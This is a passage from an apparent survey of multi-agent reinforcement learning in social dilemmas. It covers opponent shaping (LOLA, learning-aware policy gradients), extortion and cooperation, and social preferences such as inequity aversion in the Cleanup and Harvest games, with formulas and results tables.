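Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents in their commons game, the forerunner of Harvest. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. The group of twelve went through three phases:

1. **Naivety.** For about 900 episodes the agents were clumsy. They wandered, ate whatever they came across and soon stopped firing the time-out beam, which brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful.
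2. **Tragedy.** The agents became efficient harvesters and stripped the map. At the worst point it was bare about halfway through each episode, and they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.
3. **Maturity.** From about episode 1,500 they learned to fire at each other when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more abundant too. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

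The harvest recovered because agents in time-out could not eat, so fewer agents were taking apples at any one time. This would have happened whether or not the agents aimed the beam at those who took too much. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so self-interest led all of them to use it. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had refrained from using it.

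In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a working beam. It learned to keep the others out of part of the map and harvested sustainably there, while the other agents ruined the rest. An agent that controls a territory benefits from restraint because it gets the future apples that restraint makes possible. Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent a working beam and divided the map with walls. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one took most of the apples. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but lasted if one was richer than the others. The agents learned to exclude others on their own, but the designers had supplied the beam and the walls that made exclusion rewarding.

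Perolat and colleagues suggested that agents might sometimes learn to protect a commons by trial and error, without any negotiation. Later work mostly confirmed their more pessimistic result that independent learners tend to do badly in social dilemmas. It also identified a reason, which is that an independent learner ignores how its own behaviour changes what its partner learns. An agent that takes this into account can learn to cooperate purely out of self-interest.

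### Shaping a partner's learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that builds this into the learning rule. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the adjustable numbers in two agents' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. An independent learner moves $\theta^1$ in whichever direction raises $V^1$, treating $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent computes its update in three steps.

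First, it predicts how its partner will learn next, assuming that the partner is an independent learner with step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Second, it estimates its own return after the partner has taken that step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

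Third, it changes $\theta^1$ to raise this estimate, taking into account that $\Delta\theta^2$ itself depends on $\theta^1$. With its own step size $\delta$, the update is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The middle term is ordinary learning. The last term, the shaping term, multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in its partner by how much agent 1 can influence that change.

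The helping game shows the effect. Helping again takes 1 from the helper's reward and adds 5 to the recipient's. Agent 2 helps with probability $y$, and agent 1 returns the help it gets with probability $x$. Per round, agent 1 earns $5y - xy$ on average and agent 2 earns $5xy - y$. If agent 1 is an independent learner, it lowers $x$, because returning help only reduces its reward when $y$ is fixed. Once $x$ drops below 0.2, helping lowers agent 2's average reward, and cooperation ends. A LOLA agent adds the shaping term, which here is $5\eta(5-x)$. With $x = y = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, ordinary learning contributes −0.5 and shaping contributes +2.25, so agent 1 learns to return more help, but only because doing so teaches agent 2 to help.

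Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that paid each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. In the theory of Geng and colleagues, tit-for-tat is unstable among ordinary learners, but a LOLA agent also takes into account how abandoning tit-for-tat would affect what its partner learns. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the independent learner −1.54, both better than the average for two independent learners.

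"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) tested agents in the Coin Game, a grid world where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. Taking any coin earns an agent 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. Standard LOLA agents read their partner's parameters directly. When they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour instead, the figure fell to about 60 per cent.

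LOLA therefore needs no concern for others, but its designers give it a lot of information about the partner: its policy, its rewards and how it learns. Some of this information is wrong even in LOLA's own experiments. *COLA* (2022) points out that two LOLA agents each assume the other is an independent learner, so each expects to shape its partner without being shaped itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to agents that update their policies on the assumption that their opponent will give way.

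A later method, Advantage Alignment, makes the reciprocity easier to see. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula by which agent $i$ adjusts its advantage $A^i$ at step $t$:

$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)A^j_t$$

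If things have recently gone better than expected for agent $i$, the inner sum is positive and actions that benefit the others become more attractive to it. If things have gone worse than expected, actions that harm the others become more attractive. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this effect. The formula works for any number of agents, but it requires an estimate of what is good for each of them.

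### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need for access to the partner's internal workings. They joined many episodes into a single long episode, during which the partner keeps learning, and gave the agent a memory of the whole episode. The agent can then see how its partner changes, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits actions that raise the agent's reward by changing the partner's later behaviour.

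Against independent learners, these agents learned extortion, which makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner but gives the extortioner the larger share of the gains. In the helping example, an agent that returns only 30 per cent of the help it receives still gives its partner a reason to help every time. The partner then earns 0.5 per round and the extortioner earns 4.7.

When two extortioners met, they became cooperative, because each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating more and neither was as easy to exploit as an independent learner. Meulemans and colleagues found that cooperation required a mixed population, since groups of only shaping agents kept defecting. In a mixed population, shaping agents had an incentive to abandon mutual defection when they played independent learners, and to move from extortion to fair exchange when they played each other.

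This also explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its partner as taking a learning step from the partner's current policy, so the modeled partner is partly an independent learner and partly another LOLA agent. When Meulemans and colleagues let LOLA agents look many learning steps ahead, the modeled partner became less like the real one. The agents then tried to extort each other, and both did badly.

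The method also worked in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. Shaping agents got independent learners to do more of the cleaning and fire less often, and two shaping agents paired together divided the cleaning more evenly. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found that shaping also tended to produce more pro-social outcomes than independent learning in grid worlds with long episodes.

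Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that even this machinery is unnecessary. Their agents were sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game and can adapt to a partner within an episode without changing their weights. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half the time with another learning agent and half the time with a fixed partner whose probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome were set at random. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

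The agents learned to cooperate with each other through ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards. To do well against many different fixed partners, they had to work out quickly whom they were playing and adapt. This let other learners extort them, and mutual extortion again turned into cooperation. When the researchers removed the fixed partners, or told agents at the start whom they were facing, the agents ended in mutual defection. In a separate test of the step from mutual extortion to cooperation, which paired two trained extortioners, some runs with a standard learning algorithm reached cooperation but later fell back into defection.

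The fixed partners behaved randomly, so they were not pro-social. Selfish reward was enough here, but only with a mix of partners that the designers chose.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to act as an agent's learning rule. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own payoff table and experience, including the partner's observed actions. It had the best average score in tournaments across five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. However, its training partly used a shared reward. For 40 per cent of the initial training, it played against copies of itself, and both copies received credit for their average return. A change that lowered one agent's return therefore counted as an improvement if it raised the other's by more.

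### Borrowing the partner's point of view

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, took a different approach. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then estimates how the partner would fare by applying its own value function with the roles swapped:

$$Q_{\text{coop}}(s,a,b) = Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\,Q(s,\hat b,a)$$

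Here $a$ is the agent's own action, $b$ is the partner's, $\hat b$ is the predicted response to $a$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the partner's estimated value. The agent simultaneously learns a hostile policy by subtracting the second term instead of adding it.

Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one in the first section (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner). In a single round, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth $3 + 3\alpha$ and defecting is worth 4. If it expects the partner to defect, cooperating is worth $4\alpha$ and defecting is worth $1 + \alpha$. In both cases the agent prefers to cooperate once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/3, so it becomes an unconditional cooperator, which a selfish partner can exploit. Against agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it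 earned 0.7 per round and they earned 3.7.

Morri and colleagues therefore let the agent switch between cooperation and hostility. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of those expected from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation. They tested this in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The table gives the two players' combined reward per round.

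| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The switching agent can thus teach a selfish learner to cooperate without seeing the learner's rewards. It is less clear that the agent itself learns only from its own reward. It receives no other reward, but the term weighted by $\alpha$ depends on how the partner is doing, which makes it a social preference based on a guess. The designers wrote the rule for when to retaliate and when to forgive, and the agent learned only which actions help or hurt its partner in each game.

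The guess works only if both players' situations are similar enough. The method still succeeded when Morri and colleagues gave the two players different payoffs, but those payoffs kept the same order of outcomes. An agent would misjudge what helps a partner whose rewards were quite different from its own.

Retaliation helped less in CleanUp-Lite. The combined score was 14 for two PPO agents, 18 for a PPO agent and an unconditional cooperator, and 16 for a PPO agent and a switching agent. These differences may be due to chance, because scores varied widely between runs. However, the switching agent attempted about twice as many hits as the unconditional cooperator, which could have lowered the score because a partner removed by a hit cannot clean.

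### More than two players

Most of these successes involved only two players, which makes reciprocity much easier. An agent that stops helping its only partner punishes just the one who defected, but in a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning a shared river punishes cooperators as well as defectors.

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended shaping to groups of three to five agents in four games. One shaping agent among independent learners often raised the group's total reward, but by less in larger groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when shaping agents made up about a third of the group. Beyond that, they exploited the remaining learners too heavily. In a snowdrift game, where one agent shovelling is enough to clear the road for all, extra shaping agents helped settle which independent learner would shovel.

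Shaping was least effective in games that required a majority to cooperate. In one version of the commons game, three of four players had to cooperate, which happens 31 per cent of the time if everyone chooses at random. With five players, three still had to cooperate, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Cooperation was easier to discover in the larger group, so the difficulty of starting it depends on how many agents must begin together as well as on the size of the group.

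Larger populations can also cooperate without shaping if each agent meets only a few others. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) simulated 32 independent learners on networks where each played prisoner's dilemmas with its neighbours. Each agent saw only its current opponent's last move. Across 300 networks, with 100,000 rounds on each, agents defected more on networks with many connections. On randomly wired networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

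Son and colleagues explain this through the discount factor, $\gamma$. With their payoffs and $\gamma = 0.99$, always cooperating against a tit-for-tat opponent yields a discounted return of 20, while always defecting yields −19.5. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the two returns are equal. An agent with many neighbours rarely faces the same strategy twice in a row, so the retaliation it provokes tends to fall on someone else. This has much the same effect as lowering $\gamma$.

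Defection also spread more on networks with shorter paths between agents, even when the number of links stayed the same. Son and colleagues suggest this is because defection reaches everyone sooner. But they shortened the paths by rewiring local links at random, which also breaks up clusters of mutual neighbours, so the shorter paths may not be the only cause.

They also tested whether it helps agents to know whom they are playing, this time letting all 32 agents choose their partners. When agents saw only an opponent's last action, adding its identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent of interactions. With identities shown, a defector had to learn how to exploit only one chosen victim, while a popular cooperator had to learn separately to retaliate against each agent that exploited it. When agents saw the last five or ten actions as well as identities, mutual cooperation rose above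 50 per cent. Weis and colleagues also found that identifying partners prevented cooperation, but for a different reason. Their agents no longer needed to adapt during play, and this adapting had made them open to influence.

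## Simulations of agents given a concern for others

Opponent shaping gets selfish agents to cooperate by having them influence what their partners learn. A more direct approach is to reward each agent partly for how the others are doing. This works with more than two players, and in Cleanup and Harvest, where selfish learners usually fail. But the designers supply the motive to cooperate, so these simulations can only show what agents do once they have it.

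### Three kinds of social preference

A social preference adds an internal term to an agent's own reward. Here that term, $F_i$, depends on $e_1^t, \ldots, e_N^t$, where $e_j^t$ is a running total of agent $j$'s recent rewards. Comparing single steps would be misleading, because an agent that eats an apple now is not necessarily better off than one that ate a moment ago. At each step the total shrinks by a fixed fraction and the new reward is added:

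$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly past rewards fade. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.94, for example, an apple counts for about half its value after 11 steps.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compare three social terms. Let $\bar e_{-i}$ be the average running total of the agents other than $i$, and $w$ the strength of the preference. Benevolence rewards an agent for whatever the others have:

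$$F_i = w\,\bar e_{-i}$$

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, uses an angle $\phi$ to weigh the agent's own outcome against the others':

$$F_i = w\left(\cos\phi\; e_i + \sin\phi\; \bar e_{-i}\right)$$

At 0° only the agent's own total counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the others' average counts.

Inequity aversion penalises gaps between agents, with weight $\alpha$ on being behind and $\beta$ on being ahead:

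$$F_i = -\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

Suppose three agents have running totals of 10, 6 and 2, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The richest is ahead by 4 and 8, so its social term is $-0.25 \times 12/2 = -1.5$. The middle agent is behind one agent by 4 and ahead of the other by 4, which gives $-0.5 \times 4/2 - 0.25 \times 4/2 = -1.5$. The poorest is behind by 8 and 4, which gives $-0.5 \times 12/2 = -3$. Under benevolence with $w = 0.5$, the same agents would get social terms of +2, +3 and +4. A benevolent agent gains the same amount whether an extra apple goes to the richest or the poorest of the others, so benevolence can raise the group's total without making the shares more equal.

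### Being ahead in Cleanup, being behind in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues brought inequity aversion into these simulations. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had applied to single-step games, adding running totals of each agent's rewards that every agent could see. They trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, testing aversion to being behind and aversion to being ahead separately, and varying how many agents had each. They got their best results with a weight of 5 on being behind and 0.05 on being ahead.

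The 0.05 adds up because the penalty recurs at every step until the apple fades from the running total. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.94, an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses a total of $0.05/0.06$, or about 0.8 points, for an apple worth 1.

In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead raised the collective return well above that of selfish learners. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that eats while others clean gets ahead and is penalized for it. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean, since that grows apples for the others. Aversion to being behind didn't have this benefit. It gives an agent a reason to fine those who are eating, but a fine doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

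In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. Cooperating there means leaving apples alone, but an agent's lead depends on where apples happen to be, which changes quickly and has little to do with whether the agent is harvesting sustainably. Aversion to being behind helped much more, and one agent with it was enough. That agent fined the others when they got ahead by eating, so they were penalized for overharvesting immediately instead of hundreds of steps later.

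The formula shows why fining becomes attractive. If the poorest agent in the example has a weight of 5 on being behind and none on being ahead, its social term is −30. If it fines the richest agent, that agent's total drops from 10 to −40 and its own drops from 2 to 1. It is then behind only the middle agent, by 5, so its social term rises by 17.5 to −12.5, which far outweighs the point it lost.

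Hughes and colleagues also delayed the social term, and its benefit disappeared in both games. This suggests that inequity aversion works largely by solving a credit assignment problem, since it gives agents an early signal of a loss that would otherwise come too late to learn from.

The averse agent in Harvest gains by fining whoever has eaten most recently, who may not be the one damaging the stock. (The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues are instead motivated to punish what the group punishes.) Hughes and colleagues assumed in their theoretical argument that defectors would be fined more than others. They suggested that the behaviour that avoids fines may itself be cooperative, and that enforcers avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. The fines also cancelled out much of the reward from the extra apples. In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead avoided this loss, but it worked only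 if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could easily exploit the others.

In another test, two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents averse to being ahead pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to the other room, although this could only reduce their reward. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples. Selfish agents did neither. Since the other agent had no way to repay or retaliate, the giving and destroying must come directly from the agents' aversions.

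### Combining altruism with fairness

Inequity aversion has two limitations. An agent gets no credit for improving everyone's outcome equally, and running totals only look back. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to fix both. For two agents, their utility is

$$u = \left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

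where each $R$ is an agent's discounted return from the current step onwards. The number $a$ is the weight on the agent's own return, and $\rho$ controls how much inequality matters. With $\rho = 1$, the utility is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values count unequal outcomes for less. With equal weights, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 at $\rho = 1$ but only 4 at $\rho = 0.5$, the same as if each agent had received 4.

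In the test, two agents played a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, with ten runs per method. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Method | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Combined reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Group's average reward given to both | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
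| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

When both agents received the group's average reward, one cleaned and the other ate nearly everything. Each would have scored higher if both had cleaned as effectively as the agents in the first row, but they learned the less productive arrangement in all ten runs. Wei and colleagues found that lowering $a$ with $\rho$ fixed made the agents clean more. Lowering $\rho$ split the work and the apples more evenly but did not increase cleaning.

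The best setting for $a$ was 0.3, so each agent gave its partner's return more than twice the weight of its own. That much built-in concern for the partner makes it less surprising that both agents cleaned. The evidence from Harvest is more limited, because although the new utility did best there too, the comparison used two agents and a single random seed. In groups of five, stronger fairness made little difference until $\rho$ was as low as −10, and even then the group's harvest declined during training.

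### Mixed populations

Human groups contain people with very different levels of concern for others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode. Each agent had a target angle, as in social value orientation, but the formula was different:

$$u_i = r_i - w\left|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_i\right|, \qquad \theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

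The angle $\theta_i$ describes the actual division of reward between the agent and the others, again smoothed over time. With totals of 10, 6 and 2, the three agents' angles are about 22°, 45° and 76°. An agent with a target of 45° avoids the penalty whenever its reward equals the others' average, even if everyone earns very little. The linear formula, by contrast, always gives more for a higher total.

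In uniform populations, all agents shared a target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table shows the collective return and, after the slash, equality. The Harvest variant divided the apples into separate patches.

| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 / 0.90 | −10 / 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.54 |
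| Mixed, average 45° | 764 / 0.95 | 6 / 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 / 0.76 | 1,939 / 0.87 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 / 0.29 | 564 / 0.41 |

Populations of pure altruists produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Most of the altruists specialised in supporting the group. Since someone had to receive the reward, a few ate the apples, even though they preferred that the reward go to others.

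McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps agents learn more general policies and avoid this split. But their design doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average level of concern. They didn't train a uniform population at 75°, which might have done as well as the mixed one. They compared uniform and mixed populations with the same average only at 45°, where mixing made little difference to the return in either game.

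In one successful population for each game, agents with higher target angles more often left the last apple in a patch. They also kept further away from other agents, which stopped several of them from stripping the same patch together. In Cleanup, they went to the river while apples were still in view. The designers had specified a preferred division of reward, and the agents learned for themselves to space out and clean early, which helped to achieve it.

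Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mixed agents with different kinds of morality. Sixteen agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with each choosing a partner after seeing everyone's last move. Selfish agents learned from the payoffs. The others learned only from a moral reward that replaced the payoffs, a method that researchers later used to fine-tune language models. There were four pro-social types:

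- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' payoffs.
- **Deontological:** a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, and otherwise nothing.
- **Equality:** 1 if both players get the same payoff, and 0 if one exploits the other.
- **Kindness:** a reward of 5 for cooperating with anyone.

Four antisocial types had the opposite aims. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of every other type. By the end, about 70 per cent of moves were cooperative in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, compared with about 60 per cent in those with a deontological majority, even though the deontological agents nearly always cooperated.

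The deontological agents earned the lowest payoffs of any type because of the partners they chose. A deontological agent incurs a penalty only for defecting against a cooperator, so it can avoid the penalty by playing with defectors. These agents learned to seek out the most aggressive players, who exploited them. Tennant and colleagues wrote the rule but had not anticipated that agents could follow it this way.

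Selfish agents mostly defected, except in the population with an equality-minded majority, where they cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that an equality-minded agent scores best by matching its partner's move, which it can best predict from the partner's last move. It therefore tends to play roughly tit-for-tat, which gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. But mutual defection also gives both agents equal payoffs, and the equality-minded agents themselves cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time.

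### Cooperating without seeing others' rewards

The main objection to these methods is that most of them let agents read one another's rewards. A reward is a private signal in an agent's learning process, and people can't see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. Success in a simulation that supplies this information doesn't show that agents could cooperate without it.

One alternative is to reward something that agents can observe. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gave agents an extra reward for influencing what others do. Each agent predicts how its neighbours would have responded to the other actions it could have taken. Its action had influence if a neighbour's response to it differs from the average across those alternatives, for example if the neighbour heads for the river with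 probability 0.9 instead of 0.5.

In sequential social dilemmas, groups with this reward for influence collected more than strong conventional learners, which often failed to learn at all. Jaques and colleagues also used the reward to train agents to communicate over an explicit channel. In a third experiment, each agent learned a model of the others' behaviour and used it to calculate its own influence. But an agent can influence others without being concerned for them, because a threat can change a neighbour's behaviour as much as help can. The results suggest that influence helped agents coordinate in these games, but don't show that it would benefit others elsewhere.

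Mohamed and colleagues kept the standard social preferences and replaced only the information that goes into them. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It uses its own experience to learn a model $f_i$ that predicts its reward from an observation $o$, an action $a$ and the next observation $o'$. It then applies the model to another agent's experience:

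$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

An agent that has learned to expect a reward of 1 for eating an apple will estimate the same reward for any agent it sees eating one. These estimates replace the true rewards in the running totals. In the main experiments, every agent sees the whole map and gets the same reward for the same event, so the estimates can be very accurate.

The agent can use these estimates in two ways. It can add the social term to its reward, as before, or it can leave its reward unchanged and adjust how much credit each action gets, giving more to actions after which the others did better than expected. Inequity aversion worked better when added to the reward, while benevolence generally worked better when used to adjust credit.

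Mohamed and colleagues tested both in Cleanup, Harvest and a simpler game called Escape Room, where a door opens only if at least half the agents pull a lever at once. An agent loses 1 point for pulling, and every agent waiting at the door gets 10. With five agents, the highest possible total is 17, reached when three pull and two leave. Selfish agents scored about zero. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 with either true or self-estimated rewards.

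The table gives the results for the other two games, Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven. Each entry shows the group's total return before the slash and the poorest agent's return after it, both averaged over eight runs.

| Preference and source of others' rewards | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 1 |
| Benevolence, own estimates (in the credit) | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 9 |
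| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
| Inequity aversion, own estimates with look-ahead | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0 |

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better when they estimated other agents' rewards than when they were given the true ones. This was probably because only the estimating agents had a look-ahead, rather than because they didn't know the true rewards. The look-ahead added an estimate of what each other agent was about to earn, including the apples a cleaner could soon expect. Without it, a cleaning agent looks poor, and an agent that is eating may stop because it seems so far ahead. The look-ahead roughly doubled the group's total.

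The look-ahead also failed inequity-averse agents in Cleanup when each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window. They earned nothing, whether they used true or estimated rewards. The reward estimates remained accurate, but the agents misjudged the prospects of others in parts of the map they couldn't see. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the credit still collected about 1,280 apples.

Self-estimated rewards generally gave good results, except in Harvest, where benevolent agents with true rewards collected over 50% more than those with estimates. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this gap to a weaker reward model, which relied on image features that the policy had learned for another purpose and was dominated by the 50-point fine. True rewards raised production, but most agents benefited little because one agent took about 560 of the 657 points.

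In Harvest, inequity aversion with true rewards led to ruinous exchanges of fines, although Hughes and colleagues had found that aversion to being behind worked best in that game. The results varied enormously between runs, and Mohamed and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and seven agents instead of five. Still, the policing that Hughes and colleagues observed may depend heavily on such details. Also in Harvest, agents with no concern for others, whose own reward was rescaled, collected 302, and their poorest member got 31, more than under any social preference. An even distribution in Harvest is therefore weak evidence of concern for others.

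The method also assumes that agents value the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup. Agents that judged others by their own values still cooperated, and the poorest agent in the group did better than when agents could see each other's true rewards. But agents that could see the difference in value didn't divide the apples accordingly either, so the test can't show whether misjudging others would do harm in settings where agents would act on that difference.

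### Who does the work

The most productive groups often relied on a few agents that got almost nothing. In Cleanup, benevolent agents with true rewards had the highest total in the table, but their two poorest members did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout training. This arrangement suited every agent's preferences, because a benevolent agent gets credit for the apples others eat. With self-estimated inequity aversion and the look-ahead, the total was about 12 per cent lower, but each agent did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples.

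In Escape Room, somebody has to lose a point in every episode, so the agents can share the burden only by taking turns. Without further intervention, the same three agents always pulled the lever. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and reduced the value of further gains for an agent that had been ahead. In groups of five inequity-averse agents, the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to about 1.3, but the group's total fell from 17 to 13.

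The total fell because the agents shared the job without coordinating. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35 per cent of the time, and exactly three did so in 18 per cent of episodes, as often as if they had chosen independently. Giving them more accurate ledgers barely helped. They already had a motive to share the job but lacked a signal of whose turn it was, like the traffic light in the crossing game.

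## Simulations in which the concern for others evolves

In the simulations of the previous section, designers wrote the concern for others into each agent's objective. People presumably acquired theirs through genetic or cultural evolution, so several researchers have tried to evolve it in agents too. Simply selecting agents by their own scores fails, because an agent that cares about others does more of the unrewarded work, scores lower than the selfish agents it plays with, and so leaves fewer copies of itself. The simulations have to offset this disadvantage, and they differ mainly in how they do it.

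### Learning and selection on separate timescales

Wang and colleagues modelled learning and evolution as separate processes. Their agents learn quickly, by reinforcement, from a reward that includes a social preference, and selection across the population slowly changes these preferences. An evolved preference can then help with credit assignment, as inequity aversion did in the work of Hughes and colleagues.

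Each preference is a tiny neural network that computes an internal reward:

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{T}\,\sigma\left(\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ holds five numbers, one per player, with agent $i$'s own always first. Each is a running total of that player's recent rewards, which here fades by 2.5 per cent a step. Each of the network's two hidden units takes a weighted sum of the five numbers, using the weights in $\mathbf{W}$, and adds a constant from $\mathbf{b}$. The function $\sigma$ replaces a negative result with zero. The internal reward is the sum of the two outputs, weighted by $\mathbf{v}$. Evolution therefore adjusts 14 numbers, and depending on their values, the other players' rewards may raise an agent's internal reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

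Each game has five players, drawn from a population of 50 agents. An agent's fitness is a moving average of its points, which are the apples it collects minus what it loses by being fined and by fining others. Copies of fitter agents replace less fit ones. Each copy inherits the fitter agent's preference, with small random changes, and its learned policy, as if children were born knowing what their parents had learned.

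Wang and colleagues grouped agents either at random, so that any five could meet, or assortatively. Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking was based on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, an agent that had earned less than its group's average ranked as cooperative. This measure is cruder, because an agent that was merely bad at harvesting would also rank as cooperative.

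They also varied how reward networks were assigned to agents. In one version, each agent had its own network, and selection acted on that agent's score. In another, the reward networks formed a separate population. All five players in a game received the same randomly drawn network, and its fitness was the group's total score. Selection on the policies still used each agent's own score.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
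|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, a group that eats everything as fast as it can gets about 400. The two successful conditions did about as well as agents with the hand-written inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. Assortative matching did not help without a reward network, probably because the agents were still learning from apples alone, which discouraged cleaning faster than selection could favour it. In Harvest, randomly matched agents with individual networks also fined each other more than agents with a shared network did, which lowered their totals.

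### Why altruists need other altruists

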